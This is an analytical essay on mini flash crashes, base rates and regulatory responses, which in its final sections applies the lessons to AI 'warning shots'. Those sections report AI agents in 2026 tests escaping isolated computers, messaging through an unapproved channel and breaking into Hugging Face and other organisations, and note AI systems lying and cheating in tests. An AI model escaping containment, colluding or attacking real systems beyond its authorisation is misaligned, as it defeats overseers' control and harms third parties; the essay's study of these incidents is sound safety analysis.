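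When the threshold is fixed, the number of small crashes rises steeply with volatility. Suppose that in a calm month a 0.8% move within 1.5 seconds is four standard deviations. If price changes follow the bell curve, a move that large happens in about six of every 100,000 intervals. If volatility doubles, the same move is only two standard deviations and happens in about 4,600 of every 100,000, or about 700 times as often. Real price changes have fatter tails than the bell curve, so the true increase would be much smaller. Even so, the tenfold rise in small crashes in October 2008 doesn't need an explanation beyond higher volatility.

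Bank shares were especially volatile that autumn, which would also explain why they topped the list. Braun and colleagues found 717 events in 2007 and 2008 in the shares of one investment bank, Morgan Stanley, or 13% of all the events in their S&P 500 data. Johnson and Zhao found that months with higher volatility tended to have more small crashes, although the match was not exact. Any warning would have to come from the variation in small crashes that volatility does not explain, which they did not try to isolate.

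The idea has nonetheless been influential. *Modeling Systemic Risks in Financial Markets* (Rej, 2013) suggests that the fractures may be building up to another meltdown, because market volatility seemed to increase along with the cumulative number of events. A cumulative number never falls, so it will appear to move with anything else that rises over the same years.

Haldane (2011), however, made a reasonable argument against dismissing volatility as a nuisance. In *The race to zero*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of financial stability, he warned that adjusting a measure for volatility can hide what matters. He connected this to "normalisation of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how NASA staff got used to small faults before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If rising volatility is one of the steps that lead to a large crash, a count corrected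 for volatility will not show it. But volatility can be measured directly, so in that case the small crashes add nothing to the warning.

### How a fall in one share could spread

Small crashes could contribute to a large one if each made others more likely. There is some sign of this in Braun and colleagues' data. Of their 5,529 events, 1,015 shared a second with at least one other, and there were 448 such seconds. If the events had been scattered at random over the two years' trading hours, only about one pair would have shared a second. Events were more frequent in autumn 2008 and near the open and close, which by a rough calculation might raise the expected number of shared seconds to a few dozen, but hardly to 448.

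Different order books were therefore connected in some way. One fall may have set off the next through contagion, or one trader may just have been selling a basket of shares. Data recorded only to the second can't show which.

Haldane described three routes for contagion. Arbitrage spreads a fall between shares and the futures based on them, as on 6 May, and between exchanges that quote the same share. Programs that follow trends or compare related companies can also spread a fall from one share to others. He found that the correlation between S&P 500 shares was about eight percentage points higher in 2005–2010 than in 1990–2004. A given rise in volatility also came with a larger rise in correlation in the later period. That period includes the 2008 crisis, and Haldane accepted that factors other than fast trading might explain the change.

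He also sketched how one shock could make the next worse. Large price moves tend to come in clumps, so a market maker who has just seen one expects more and widens the gap between bids and offers for protection. This makes the market thinner and easier to move. The account fits the report by Henrichs and colleagues that small crashes cluster by day.

Other evidence suggests that small shocks mostly die out. In *“Price-Quakes” Shaking the World's Stock Exchanges*, Andersen, Nowak and colleagues (2011) studied how price moves pass between national stock markets and found a threshold. Traders appeared to ignore small changes abroad and react disproportionately to large ones. If something similar holds between shares, thousands of small crashes could occur without affecting anything else, and they would not help predict the effects of a shock above the threshold. However, the study is about national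 markets rather than individual shares, and people react differently from programs.

The most careful treatment of the question is *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a 2011 review that Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial bubbles, and S. von der Becke wrote for the British government's Foresight programme. They doubted that Nanex's count was much use because the events were too mild for their purposes and had not become more frequent over time, which made it hard to blame fast trading. But they warned against discarding the information, because in earthquakes and epileptic seizures small events can be precursors of large ones.

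Sornette and von der Becke were mainly concerned about feedback between traders. They had fitted a model from earthquake research, the self-exciting process, to trading records. In this model, each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. If each event directly triggers *n* others on average, one initial event leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *n*) events in total. The total is two if *n* is 0.5 and ten if *n* is 0.9, and once *n* reaches one the sequence need not stop. They reported that self-excitation in trading was abnormally high on 6 May, but the result was preliminary and unpublished.

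If they are right, the warning sign is how strongly events trigger one another. The daily total is a poor measure of this because ten unrelated small crashes and a chain of ten give the same count.

Sornette and von der Becke also distinguished two types of flash crash. In a large, busy market like the E-mini, many traders can herd and sell at once. In a single, thinly traded share, a crash comes from a lack of offers and its effects stay local. Most small crashes look like the second type, although the companies most affected were large and actively traded. On this view, a record of small crashes gives little information about the risk of herding.

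Sornette and von der Becke turned to agent-based models for herding, which simulate many traders with simple rules. In one by Harras and Sornette, traders adapt to recent conditions and imitate each other, and these habits reinforce each other until prices reach an unsustainable level and crash. The warning in this model is the build-up of imitation, and the crash does not require a run of small crashes beforehand. Rej proposed a simulation closer to contagion, in which failures in one network, such as trading platforms, break links in another, but he presented the algorithm without results. Sornette and von der Becke admit that agent-based models in general are hard to check against data, because they have many settings and a small change in one can completely alter the outcome.

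### Testing the count as a warning

The simplest warning sign is that at least one small crash happened today. The catalogue averages 14 a day, so this was true on nearly every trading day. If the sign appears on 95% of ordinary days, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, even if it appears before every large crash, so it is useless however closely small and large crashes are related.

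Small crashes could serve as a warning of a large one only if they change in frequency, size, or the number of stocks they hit at once.

The rate can be tested crudely on the monthly figures. Suppose an alarm sounds after any month with more than 30 small crashes per trading day. It would have sounded after September, October and November 2008, which had 50, 127 and 35 a day, but no market-wide flash crash followed within the next month. It would almost certainly not have sounded after April 2010, the month before the Flash Crash. If Golub and colleagues did pick the four busiest months, April had fewer small crashes than May's 491, or at most 23 a day. The average for 2010 outside May was six a day.

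The rule would therefore have produced three false alarms and missed the one large crash. The estimated likelihood ratio is zero, but this estimate is nearly worthless because it rests on a single large crash. If April 2010 had qualified as an alarm month, the ratio would have been 20, since three of the other 60 months had alarms, and that estimate would have been just as unreliable. Still, the catalogue contains no positive evidence of a warning.

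Even a good alarm would have been hard to act on. If a market-wide crash comes about once in 60 months, the chance of one next month is 1.7%. An alarm three times as likely to sound before a crash as at other times would raise this to 4.8%, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false.

Size is a more promising sign in other fields. *Variations of trends of indicators describing complex systems* (Keilis-Borok and Soloviev, 2010) found that relatively large background disturbances became more frequent before economic recessions, surges in homicides in a large city, magnetic storms and strong earthquakes. Small crashes were larger on average in May 2010 than in autumn 2008, but the May average mostly reflects 6 May and the weeks after it, and Golub and colleagues give no averages for the months before.

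The number of shares falling together seems the most likely measure to have carried a warning, because a market-wide crash differs from a small one in how many shares fall at once. The research that Braun and colleagues cite on joint moves counted one-minute moves of more than four times the current volatility in American shares from 2001 to 2013. The monthly number declined slightly, even as joint moves became more important, so someone who tracked only the total would have thought the market was getting a little safer. The research does not settle whether joint moves became more common in the weeks before 6 May.

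Haldane mentions another possible warning sign, which is not based on small crashes. Easley and colleagues devised a measure of the imbalance between buy and sell orders and found that it rose sharply before the Flash Crash. Its value as a warning depends on how often it also rises when no crash follows. Haldane noted that economists have had mixed success in finding reliable early warnings.

### Testing one small crash by the barriers that were left

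Minor events can also be assessed individually instead of counted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactor faults since 1979 through its accident precursor programme. Its analysts take whatever failed as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safety systems would have failed too, damaging the reactor's core. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. A frequent fault can therefore score lower than one that has happened only once.

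The same question applies to the fall in Goldman Sachs's share price on 7 October 2008, which the table compares with the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The entries for Goldman Sachs are partly inferred from the price's immediate recovery.

| Barrier | Goldman Sachs, 7 October 2008 | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough bids on one exchange | Failed | Failed |
| Bids for the same share on other exchanges | Held | Failed for many shares |
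| Market makers in other shares keep quoting | Held | Many withdrew |
| Enough bids in the E-mini | No sign that the fall affected them | Fell below 1% of the morning's level |
| Five-second halt in the E-mini | Not needed | Worked |

For the Goldman Sachs crash to become market-wide, three more barriers would have had to fail: the bids on other exchanges, the market makers in other shares and the bids in the E-mini. If each had, say, a one in 20 chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in 8,000.

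The weak point is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. On 6 May many firms' programs paused in response to the same fall in prices, so once one barrier failed, the next became far more likely to fail. If the first had a one in 20 chance of failing, and each of the other two then had an even chance, the probability of all three failing would rise to one in 80. The risk of a large crash therefore depends mostly on how far the barriers share a weakness, and a small crash that stops at the first barrier gives no information about that.

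None of the 18,520 events in the catalogue grew into a market-wide crash, if the official account is right that the crash of 6 May began with a sale of futures and not with a small crash in a share. When something has never happened in a large number of independent trials, statisticians put the upper limit of its probability at about three divided by the number of trials, which here is about one in 6,200. But the events were far from independent, and using the 1,282 trading days instead gives a much looser limit of about one in 430. The long run of harmless small crashes was therefore weaker reassurance than the total suggests, especially as safeguards and trading methods were changing over the five years.

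The barrier test also ranks incidents differently from a count. The fall in Goldman Sachs's price and thousands like it score low. The botched basket trade of 27 April 2010 scores somewhat higher because it affected more than 80 companies at once. The incidents closest to 6 May are the few occasions in autumn 2008 when the E-mini ran so short of bids that the exchange's safeguard halted it. In those cases the central market had already failed, and the remaining barriers were the halt and firms' willingness to keep quoting share prices. On 6 May the halt worked again, but many of the firms had stopped quoting.

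## What regulators said about the small crashes, and what they did

Twelve days after the crash of 6 May 2010, staff at the two American regulators mentioned the E-mini halts of autumn 2008 in their preliminary report, but by then the halts could only help to explain the crash. Officials had made little of the small failures before the crash because the SEC could not see most of them. They also made little of them afterwards, because an SEC official reviewed some of the larger ones and concluded that they were mostly human mistakes, with little bearing on whether the whole market might crash again.

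### What the SEC could see before 6 May 2010

The SEC had no system of its own for following trading order by order. When something went wrong, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management, SEC staff asked the exchanges, FINRA and the firm that had made the error for information. This works for an incident somebody has already noticed, like Google's fall in 2008, but it can't find or count thousands of half-second falls of 1% in shares nobody was watching.

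After the crash of 6 May 2010, CFTC and SEC staff wrote that trading now took place in microseconds, while the processes for collecting data on it were neither standardized nor fully automated. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC staff member who worked on the official report, describes how regulators assembled the data. The CFTC put together the E-mini's order book within a few weeks because the contract trades on a single exchange. But each stock exchange kept its records in its own format, and a dedicated SEC team needed from June until mid-August to combine them.

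Even then, the team mostly worked minute by minute. The firms and exchanges that supplied the data had warned that nobody could reconstruct trading to the millisecond, and Berman accepted that the analysis might have missed very brief events. A mini flash crash lasts at most a second and a half, so a minute-by-minute method that could explain the large crash would have missed nearly all of the small ones.

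The SEC knew about some larger failures in single shares, such as the falls in Google and Rambus that it cited in January 2010. That month it also asked for comments on the overall structure of the market. Several trading firms replied in late April. Getco, a high-frequency trader, described the stock market as robust even in times of stress, and other firms thought automated traders were unlikely to make it unstable. Angel sent his last letter asking for automatic halts on 30 April, three days after Getco's.

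Before May 2010, the SEC had no record of sub-second crashes, so it would be unfair to say it discounted them. Its slowness to act on Angel's request is harder to defend, because the collapses he cited were public and his remedy required only prices that exchanges already had. Single-stock circuit breakers with the 10% threshold he had suggested were running by June, about a month after the May crash.

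### Gregg Berman's review of 104 events

In *Market Structure*, a talk to a securities industry conference that September, Berman (2011) said the circuit breakers had the side effect of drawing attention to every large, rapid move in the shares they covered. Traders, reporters and academics began to describe these moves as single-share versions of 6 May and as evidence of deep faults in the market. Berman disagreed, speaking for himself and not for the SEC.

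His evidence came from notices published by the exchanges and FINRA. From June 2010 to May 2011, circuit breakers halted trading 43 times in 29 stocks. From August 2010 to May 2011, another 61 price spikes led the exchanges to consider cancelling trades but caused no halt, because the circuit breakers either did not yet cover the security or were not in effect at that hour. They applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m.

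Seventeen of the 104 events coincided with news about the company during the trading day. In 16 of those, the news came from the media, the web or rumours rather than the company. Berman believed that many of the others were "fat-finger" errors, or mistakes in entering an order. For example, a trader who wants to sell a $50 share for at least $52 might type $25 by mistake. The order should have waited in the book, but it will trade at once, at any price down to $25. In other cases the public record showed an order far larger than the book could fill. A few trades seemed to have been real but wrongly reported, and sometimes a person or a system had released a block of orders by accident.

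None of the events appeared to him to come from market makers suddenly withdrawing their quotes, which had alarmed him most about 6 May, so he called the name "mini-flash crashes" incorrect and misleading. He thought the name mattered because regulators would need a different remedy if market makers were abandoning individual shares at random than if traders were mistyping orders, which called for better checks and a halt that waited briefly to let the price correct itself.

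By June 2013 Berman was head of the SEC's Office of Analytics and Research. At another industry conference, he rejected the idea that small crashes precede a large one as tremors may precede an earthquake. Financial Advisor reported that he called it a "popular meme" and said that critics who blamed everything on electronic trading might be looking in the wrong place. Carrier Management reported that he blamed "sloppiness, combined with a lack of checks and balances". A trader might add an extra zero, for example, or a portfolio manager might accidentally ask for a large order to be executed all at once instead of gradually. He also said the SEC had found that high-frequency tactics neither caused nor amplified the small crashes it had examined, though by then he had looked into only a few.

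Berman made his broadest defence of the market at a panel discussion in January 2014, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Trading Stocks in America* (2014). He estimated that investors made about 30 million trades a day, of which an exchange might cancel nine because of a problem. He did not consider such a market broken, unlike his Volkswagen, which had recently failed to start. He also denied that market complexity caused small crashes or Knight's failure. He said a typical blip came from somebody who meant to buy 800 shares of a stock that trades 8,000 a day and entered 85,000 instead.

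### The Credit Suisse study

A January 2013 study by the bank Credit Suisse seemed to support Berman. The bank's analyst Ana Avramovic examined the circuit-breaker halts from June 2010 to December 2012, leaving out extremely cheap or illiquid stocks. According to Financial Advisor, she attributed 85% of them to news and 9% to human error. The other 6%, or 21 halts, came from a "bad print", an extreme price that pointed to a computer program. These figures imply about 350 halts in total. Credit Suisse had an interest in the question, since it ran trading programs itself and the New York Stock Exchange had fined it over one of them.

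The two reviews were reassuring for different reasons, and their findings are hard to reconcile. Berman tied only 16% of his events to news. Even if all 17 news events were among his 43 halts, he would have tied 40% of the halts to news, less than half of Avramovic's proportion. The mix of companies may account for part of the difference. Berman's year covered mainly large companies, while the rule began covering many low-priced stocks in August 2011, and small companies' shares probably move 10% on news more often. Berman and Avramovic may also have defined news differently. Either way, identifying the cause of a halt seems to have been partly a matter of judgement.

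### A hundred large moves and more than a thousand small ones

Berman and Avramovic's count also measured something different from Nanex's. The table's annual rates are scaled from the period each count covered.

| Count | What qualified | Period | Events | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanex catalogue | 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, at least ten ticks | 2010 without May | 1,327 | about 1,440 |
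| Berman, halts | 10% within five minutes, in covered stocks | June 2010–May 2011 | 43 | 43 |
| Berman, other spikes | Exchanges reviewed trades for cancellation | Aug. 2010–May 2011 | 61 | about 73 |
| Avramovic, halts | 10% within five minutes, without very cheap or illiquid stocks | June 2010–Dec. 2012 | about 350 | about 135 |

Under Nanex's rule, there were about twelve times as many events a year as in Berman's two groups combined. The events also differed in kind. The average small crash moved the price far too little to cause a halt, while a share that slides 10% over four minutes on bad news causes a halt but isn't a mini flash crash. Only price collapses that are both very large and very fast belong to both sets.

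News will seem more important if we look only at halts, because it can move a price a long way and keep it there. Avramovic's 85% is therefore almost no evidence about moves that last half a second. Even if Berman was entirely right about his hundred or so events, more than a thousand a year would remain unexplained. Some critics made the opposite mistake, citing the thousands of events in Nanex's count as if each were like the fall of Progress Energy or Anadarko, when most were far smaller.

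The British regulator, the FCA, later chose a sample that suits the question better. In an analysis excerpted by Markets Media, its researchers started from halts in the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange between January 2014 and June 2015. They excluded price rises, halts caused by news, and halts near the opening or closing auctions. This left 51 halts, which let them study how prices fall when there is no obvious reason. The FCA's research on these companies found that high-frequency traders made such moves worse, the opposite of what Berman had said about the American cases.

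### Human error as the cause

Berman discounted the small crashes mainly because he believed mistakes started most of them. Braun and colleagues' findings give this some support, because one badly judged order could have caused many of the events they studied.

But the argument separates the small crashes from 6 May less clearly than he suggested. According to the official account, the large crash also started with one badly designed order, the fund's sale of futures. The fund had not made a typing error, but its order was quite close to Berman's later example of a manager whose large order is executed all at once. If starting with a human mistake were enough to show that the market was sound, much the same could be said of the market on 6 May.

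Sal Arnuk, a partner at the brokerage firm Themis Trading, raised a similar objection in comments to Financial Advisor after the 2013 speech. He asked why the market in a large company's shares should widen so much when somebody makes a typing error. He said the market was "set up to extract the most amount of pain from any mistake".

Critics of the SEC could point to an older accident for comparison. On 1 September 2004 a trader who meant to buy $10.8 million of shares sent the floor of the New York Stock Exchange an order for $10.8 billion, about a third of the exchange's usual daily trading. Brokers on the floor called for sellers while they checked whether the order was real. It was cancelled soon afterwards, without wider disruption. This is a single case, but it supports Arnuk's point that the damage from an error depends on the market that receives the order.

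Berman's other claim, that market makers had not withdrawn, matters more because their withdrawal made 6 May so severe. The order-level evidence is mixed, with Golub and colleagues' measurements of spreads supporting the claim and those of Henrichs and colleagues counting against it. Berman presented the claim as his own observation in 2011, when the SEC still had no convenient way to look at cancelled quotes.

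The regulators' own advisers had been more worried. The joint advisory committee of the CFTC and SEC, whose first task was to review 6 May, warned in its February 2011 recommendations that order books could empty and prices crash even when nothing extraordinary was happening, because orders arrive so fast and traders can cancel them instantly. Both the committee and Berman could be right, because he was explaining a particular set of events and the committee was describing a weakness in the market that would remain even if each event had a good explanation.

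Themis Trading's *US Market Structure, the SEC, and Shepard Tones* (2013) argued that flaws in the market look small to regulators who consider them one at a time. Its examples include unfair order types, leaks from private data feeds and the rebates that exchanges pay for orders. The criticism of the regulators' method is reasonable, but the examples mostly concern fairness to investors, and the firm does not explain how these practices would combine to cause a crash.

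Berman's view of complexity seems to have changed too. In 2010 he wondered whether markets had become so complex and fast that only the most sophisticated firms could keep track of their own trading, and thought the answer was apparently yes for many firms. In 2014 he said complexity did not seem to be the cause of the small failures. The statements are compatible, since complexity doesn't make anyone mistype an order but can make other firms less sure how to respond to one. That uncertainty emptied the order books on 6 May.

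### Quick recoveries and cancelled trades

Small crashes also looked harmless because many prices recovered quickly. Braun and colleagues found that full recoveries were less common than people assumed. Even when prices do recover, that is weak evidence of safety. On 6 May the market was back near its starting point within about half an hour, and Haldane still called that crash a near miss.

Berman's example from that day shows how much a recovery depends on whether other people are willing to buy. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble was down 23%, and in the next minute, as almost 500,000 of its shares changed hands, the loss reached 36%. Berman could not understand why nobody in the market had put up about $25 million to buy shares in a famous company at a 23% discount. The price then rose more than 25% in five minutes. When one company's shares collapse on an otherwise calm day,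 somebody nearly always buys them, but that tells us little about what buyers will do when everything is falling and they suspect that their data is wrong.

Exchanges limited the harm by cancelling the worst trades, and Berman cited the small number of cancellations as evidence that the market worked. By that measure, the market also worked on 6 May, when exchanges cancelled just over 20,000 trades, less than 0.07% of his 30 million. A failure rate per trade is not very informative when all the failures happen within a few minutes and affect hundreds of securities.

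Cancellation also left many losses in place. On 6 May it applied only to trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who sold at a 55% discount got nothing back. Traders also could not be sure which trades the exchanges would cancel. In May 2013, for example, the exchanges treated Anadarko differently from the two electricity companies. This uncertainty may itself do some damage, because a trader who thinks a purchase might be cancelled has less reason to buy during a collapse.

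### Investor confidence and habituation

Berman's concern for investor confidence led him to make two different arguments. In 2011 he asked who would want to invest in a market full of mini-flash crashes. That concern is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about the crashes. In 2013 he said there was no excuse for the errors behind them because they hurt confidence so much.

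It is not clear that the small crashes drove investors away. At a U.S. Senate (2014) subcommittee hearing on 18 June, Hal Scott of Harvard Law School said that investors had put at least a net $50 billion into American-listed companies since the Flash Crash. Andrew Brooks, who ran American share trading at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, cited a Gallup poll showing that household ownership of shares was well below its historical level. Neither figure separates the effect of small crashes from that of the 2008 financial crisis, which probably had a much larger effect.

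People had also become used to the small crashes. Berman noted in 2011 that the first circuit-breaker halts had been serious news, and that a year later hardly anyone mentioned them. His point was that the phrase "mini flash crash" had become a cliché, but his remark also fairly describes people getting used to a warning. Haldane had addressed this in Beijing two months earlier, arguing that regulators did not need a second flash crash to show that the first was no fluke, and that waiting for one would "normalise deviance".

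The British government's Foresight project listed the same habit as a cause of instability in markets. Berman had just read its summary papers and quoted this finding to his audience. He also quoted its finding that there was no direct evidence that fast computer trading had increased volatility. He thought the two seemed a bit contradictory and asked, "What's a regulator to do?"

The findings are compatible, because programs can leave everyday volatility unchanged and still make rare breakdowns worse. Berman himself had described an example the year before. On 6 May, the number of bids close to the best price in the E-mini stayed stable for most of the day, which kept the spread narrow, but the total number of contracts that buyers wanted fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The usual signs of a healthy market therefore showed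 little wrong until very late.

Small crashes were so common that reacting to each one would have wasted time, so getting used to them is not always a mistake. It becomes dangerous when people stop checking whether the crashes are getting larger or hitting more shares at once. Berman can't fairly be accused of that, since he ended the same speech by asking for more data.

### Missing data after 2010

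Before the crash, the SEC's best excuse was that it lacked data, and that excuse remained partly valid for several years. In 2010, Nanex showed that a company with a commercial data feed could search for sub-second events. That year the SEC asked the industry what tools professional traders used to follow the market live, and in January 2013 it launched its own system, MIDAS, developed by the automated trading firm Tradeworx.

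According to Carrier Management, MIDAS covers every order posted on the national exchanges, including changes and cancellations, and every trade made off the exchanges. FindKnowDo's *SEC Associate Director Gregg E. Berman Delivers Speech on Transformational Technologies* lists its main uses as live market monitoring, reconstruction of particular events and research to inform policy. With such a system, the SEC could have kept a running count of small crashes and checked Berman's 2011 claim about market makers against a much larger sample.

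But the exchanges' feeds do not identify who sent an order, so MIDAS alone could not show whether high-frequency traders had caused or amplified a crash. A rule the SEC adopted in 2011 gave each large trader a single identifier, but it was attached only to trades. To see who had cancelled quotes, the SEC needed the consolidated audit trail, a record it had first proposed in May 2010 that would link every order, cancellation and trade to the firm responsible. That October, Berman said he could have given his speech on the Flash Crash months earlier if the audit trail had existed. At the 2014 hearing, Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the subcommittee, complained that the SEC had twice extended the deadline for a plan, to 30 September 2014 at the earliest.

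### The rules that followed

Regulators did a good deal in response to the crashes, despite doubting that the small ones were warnings. These were the main measures.

| Measure | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | June 2010 | Pause trading after a 10% move within five minutes |
| Market access rule | Adopted November 2010 | Makes brokers check orders for errors and credit limits before they reach an exchange |
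| MIDAS | January 2013 | Lets SEC staff follow and reconstruct trading |
| Price bands, or "limit up–limit down" | From April 2013 | Prevent trades too far from the recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the limit |

Berman explained the purpose of the halts in 2010 by comparing the market to a stadium. Everyone can see the field if they all stand or all sit, but if half stand and half sit, there is a mess. On 6 May each firm's program had paused at a different time and in a different way, and a halt for everyone would avoid that. The exchanges first applied the halts to the S&P 500 companies and soon added the Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded funds.

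Price bands were an improvement for the kind of event Berman had reviewed, because a typing error no longer had to stop trading for everyone. For large companies, the band was normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that had been trading at about $50 could not trade below about $47.50. The bands would stop a fall like Progress Energy's, but they would still allow the hypothetical order that pushed a price from $50 to $49, and most of the events in the Nanex catalogue. At first the bands did not apply near the open and the close, when the share prices of Anadarko and the two electricity companies collapsed in May 2013. Berman had warned in 2010 that the bands would treat the symptom of erratic prices but not necessarily the cause.

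In 2013 the SEC also proposed stricter rules for the technology of exchanges and other trading venues, but the proposal left out most trading firms, including those like Knight. For them the main safeguard was still the market access rule, which Knight's managers had wrongly believed they were following.

Most of these measures made sense whoever was right about the small crashes. Order checks guard against mistyped orders, and halts help when order books suddenly empty. The dispute mattered more for the measures regulators did not take. Haldane raised the idea of requiring every order to stay in the book for a minimum time, which would have made quotes more reliable in a crisis but trading more expensive on ordinary days. He also discussed firmer duties for market makers to keep quoting, but admitted that such duties are hard to define and enforce. American regulators banned stub quotes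 but did not require market makers to keep buying in a crash.

That gap came up at the 2014 hearing, which Warner opened by recalling a series of mini flash crashes on 13 May that year. Scott said the SEC's circuit breakers had largely dealt with the risk of another Flash Crash, but he also wanted an automatic "kill switch" that would cut off any firm whose trading passed a set limit. Jeffrey Solomon, chief executive of the investment bank Cowen and Company, was less confident. He pointed out that trading programs had no obligation to buy when everyone else was selling, and that on 6 May 2010 they had all widened their quotes for the same reason. In that respect, he said, "we are no better today" than in 2010. Brooks criticized the obsession with speed but thought the price bands had been a great success.

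The opening of trading on 24 August 2015 gave some support to both sides. The pauses limited how far individual prices could fall, but the trouble with exchange-traded funds that morning bore out Haldane's 2011 warning that halts confined to single securities or exchanges might not be enough when prices were so closely linked.

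## What the trading record implies for reading minor AI incidents

Researchers who argued about small crashes could search years of trading records. People who work on AI safety are having a similar argument with far less data. In July 2026 AI programs that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and developers have since disclosed a series of smaller cases. Most did little damage, and they could be either early signs of something much worse or separate mistakes with local causes. The two tests from the markets, comparing a count with its base rate and checking how many barriers remained, can help tell which.

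### What counts as a warning shot

AI safety writers use "warning shot" for a failure that alerts people to a larger danger, but they disagree about how bad the failure must be. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety, defines it as an event caused by AI that greatly increases concern about AI as a threat to human survival. The entry traces the term to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. *Preparing for a warning shot* counts any public display of misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, that doesn't wipe out humanity. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe, which no AI incident so far has come close to being, and calls milder events warning signs.

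The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, objects that the idea of a warning shot is circular. Calling an incident a warning shot is a conclusion, because by definition nothing terrible happened. People can disagree about whether the same incident was a narrow escape or a minor bug that an engineer can patch. Gwern blames many large accidents on "normalization of deviance", the same habit that Haldane warned about after the Flash Crash.

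Stock market history supports Gwern on this, since Nanex and Berman drew opposite conclusions from sudden falls in single shares. But whether a small failure is evidence of a larger danger is a separate question from whether anybody acts on it. The SEC did not use Angel's good evidence until after the Flash Crash, when it changed its rules even though Berman never accepted that the small crashes were warnings.

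Few writers seem to compare AI incidents directly with flash crashes. Writers on AI warning shots more often compare them with pandemics, nuclear near misses and aircraft accidents. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post, lists a stock market crash among possible warning shots, but only as something AI might cause.

### The case that warnings will be wasted

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2022) argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that governments would probably not respond sensibly to such warnings. His evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. He had told colleagues in early 2021 that biological safety after COVID-19 was a practice run for AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and only a handful of researchers wanted the experiments,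 yet he saw almost no progress towards a ban. He thought AI would be much harder because companies expect large profits from it and the danger is more abstract.

In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that COVID-19 is a single example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He suggested there might still be a 10% chance of sane government behaviour on AI. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post listed cases where governments acted strongly, including the Y2K bug and asteroid tracking. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg that supports Soares's view, because it found that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

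Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who also work on AI safety, thought Soares was looking at the wrong audience. They hoped a warning shot would persuade AI companies, not governments. Two other commenters offered rough probabilities for this kind of hope:

- Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%, the chance that developers and others would then shift resources to safety at 80%, and the chance that this would be enough at 70%. Multiplied together, these give less than 5.6%.
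- Eli Lifland thought a warning shot much more likely, at 75%. He gave a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, 35% that they could get it carried out, and 5% that it would make the difference between disaster and success. The product is 0.66%.

Lifland was far more confident that small failures would occur, but still arrived at the lower total. Most of the difference comes from the last step, whether the response would be sufficient, which cannot be settled by counting incidents.

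Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, published in August 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They noted that AI systems had already lied and cheated in tests, and that people had mostly responded with a "collective shrug". They also argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not act so clumsily that people could stop it. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could respond by promising to build a smarter one.

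In their comparison with primates, they write that an animal a tenth of the way to being human does not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. The break that Johnson and Zhao reported in the pattern of price moves makes it similarly difficult to forecast large market events from small ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn from failures the way engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires and coolant. AI developers usually retrain a system until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it.

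Fear of looking foolish may also delay a response. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students held back to avoid looking silly, and that a fire alarm works by giving everyone permission to leave.

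Sceptics of AI risk would also be hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study finding that their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Moving them from 0.10% to 10% would take evidence with a ratio of about 110.

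### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that works through a long task, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could attack software. It ran them with reduced safeguards, on computers that it meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, looking for ways to pass the test, got out, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

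*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the scale of the incident, drawing on OpenAI's report and an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They took full control of one Hugging Face server but did no major damage. 80,000 Hours regards losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem, so it has reason to emphasise the case, but OpenAI's own account is hardly milder.

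OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted Anthropic's report on his blog, adds that six runs were involved, four of them affecting the same organisation. In September Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

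The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed its own case on 4 August, in which it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The model was Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

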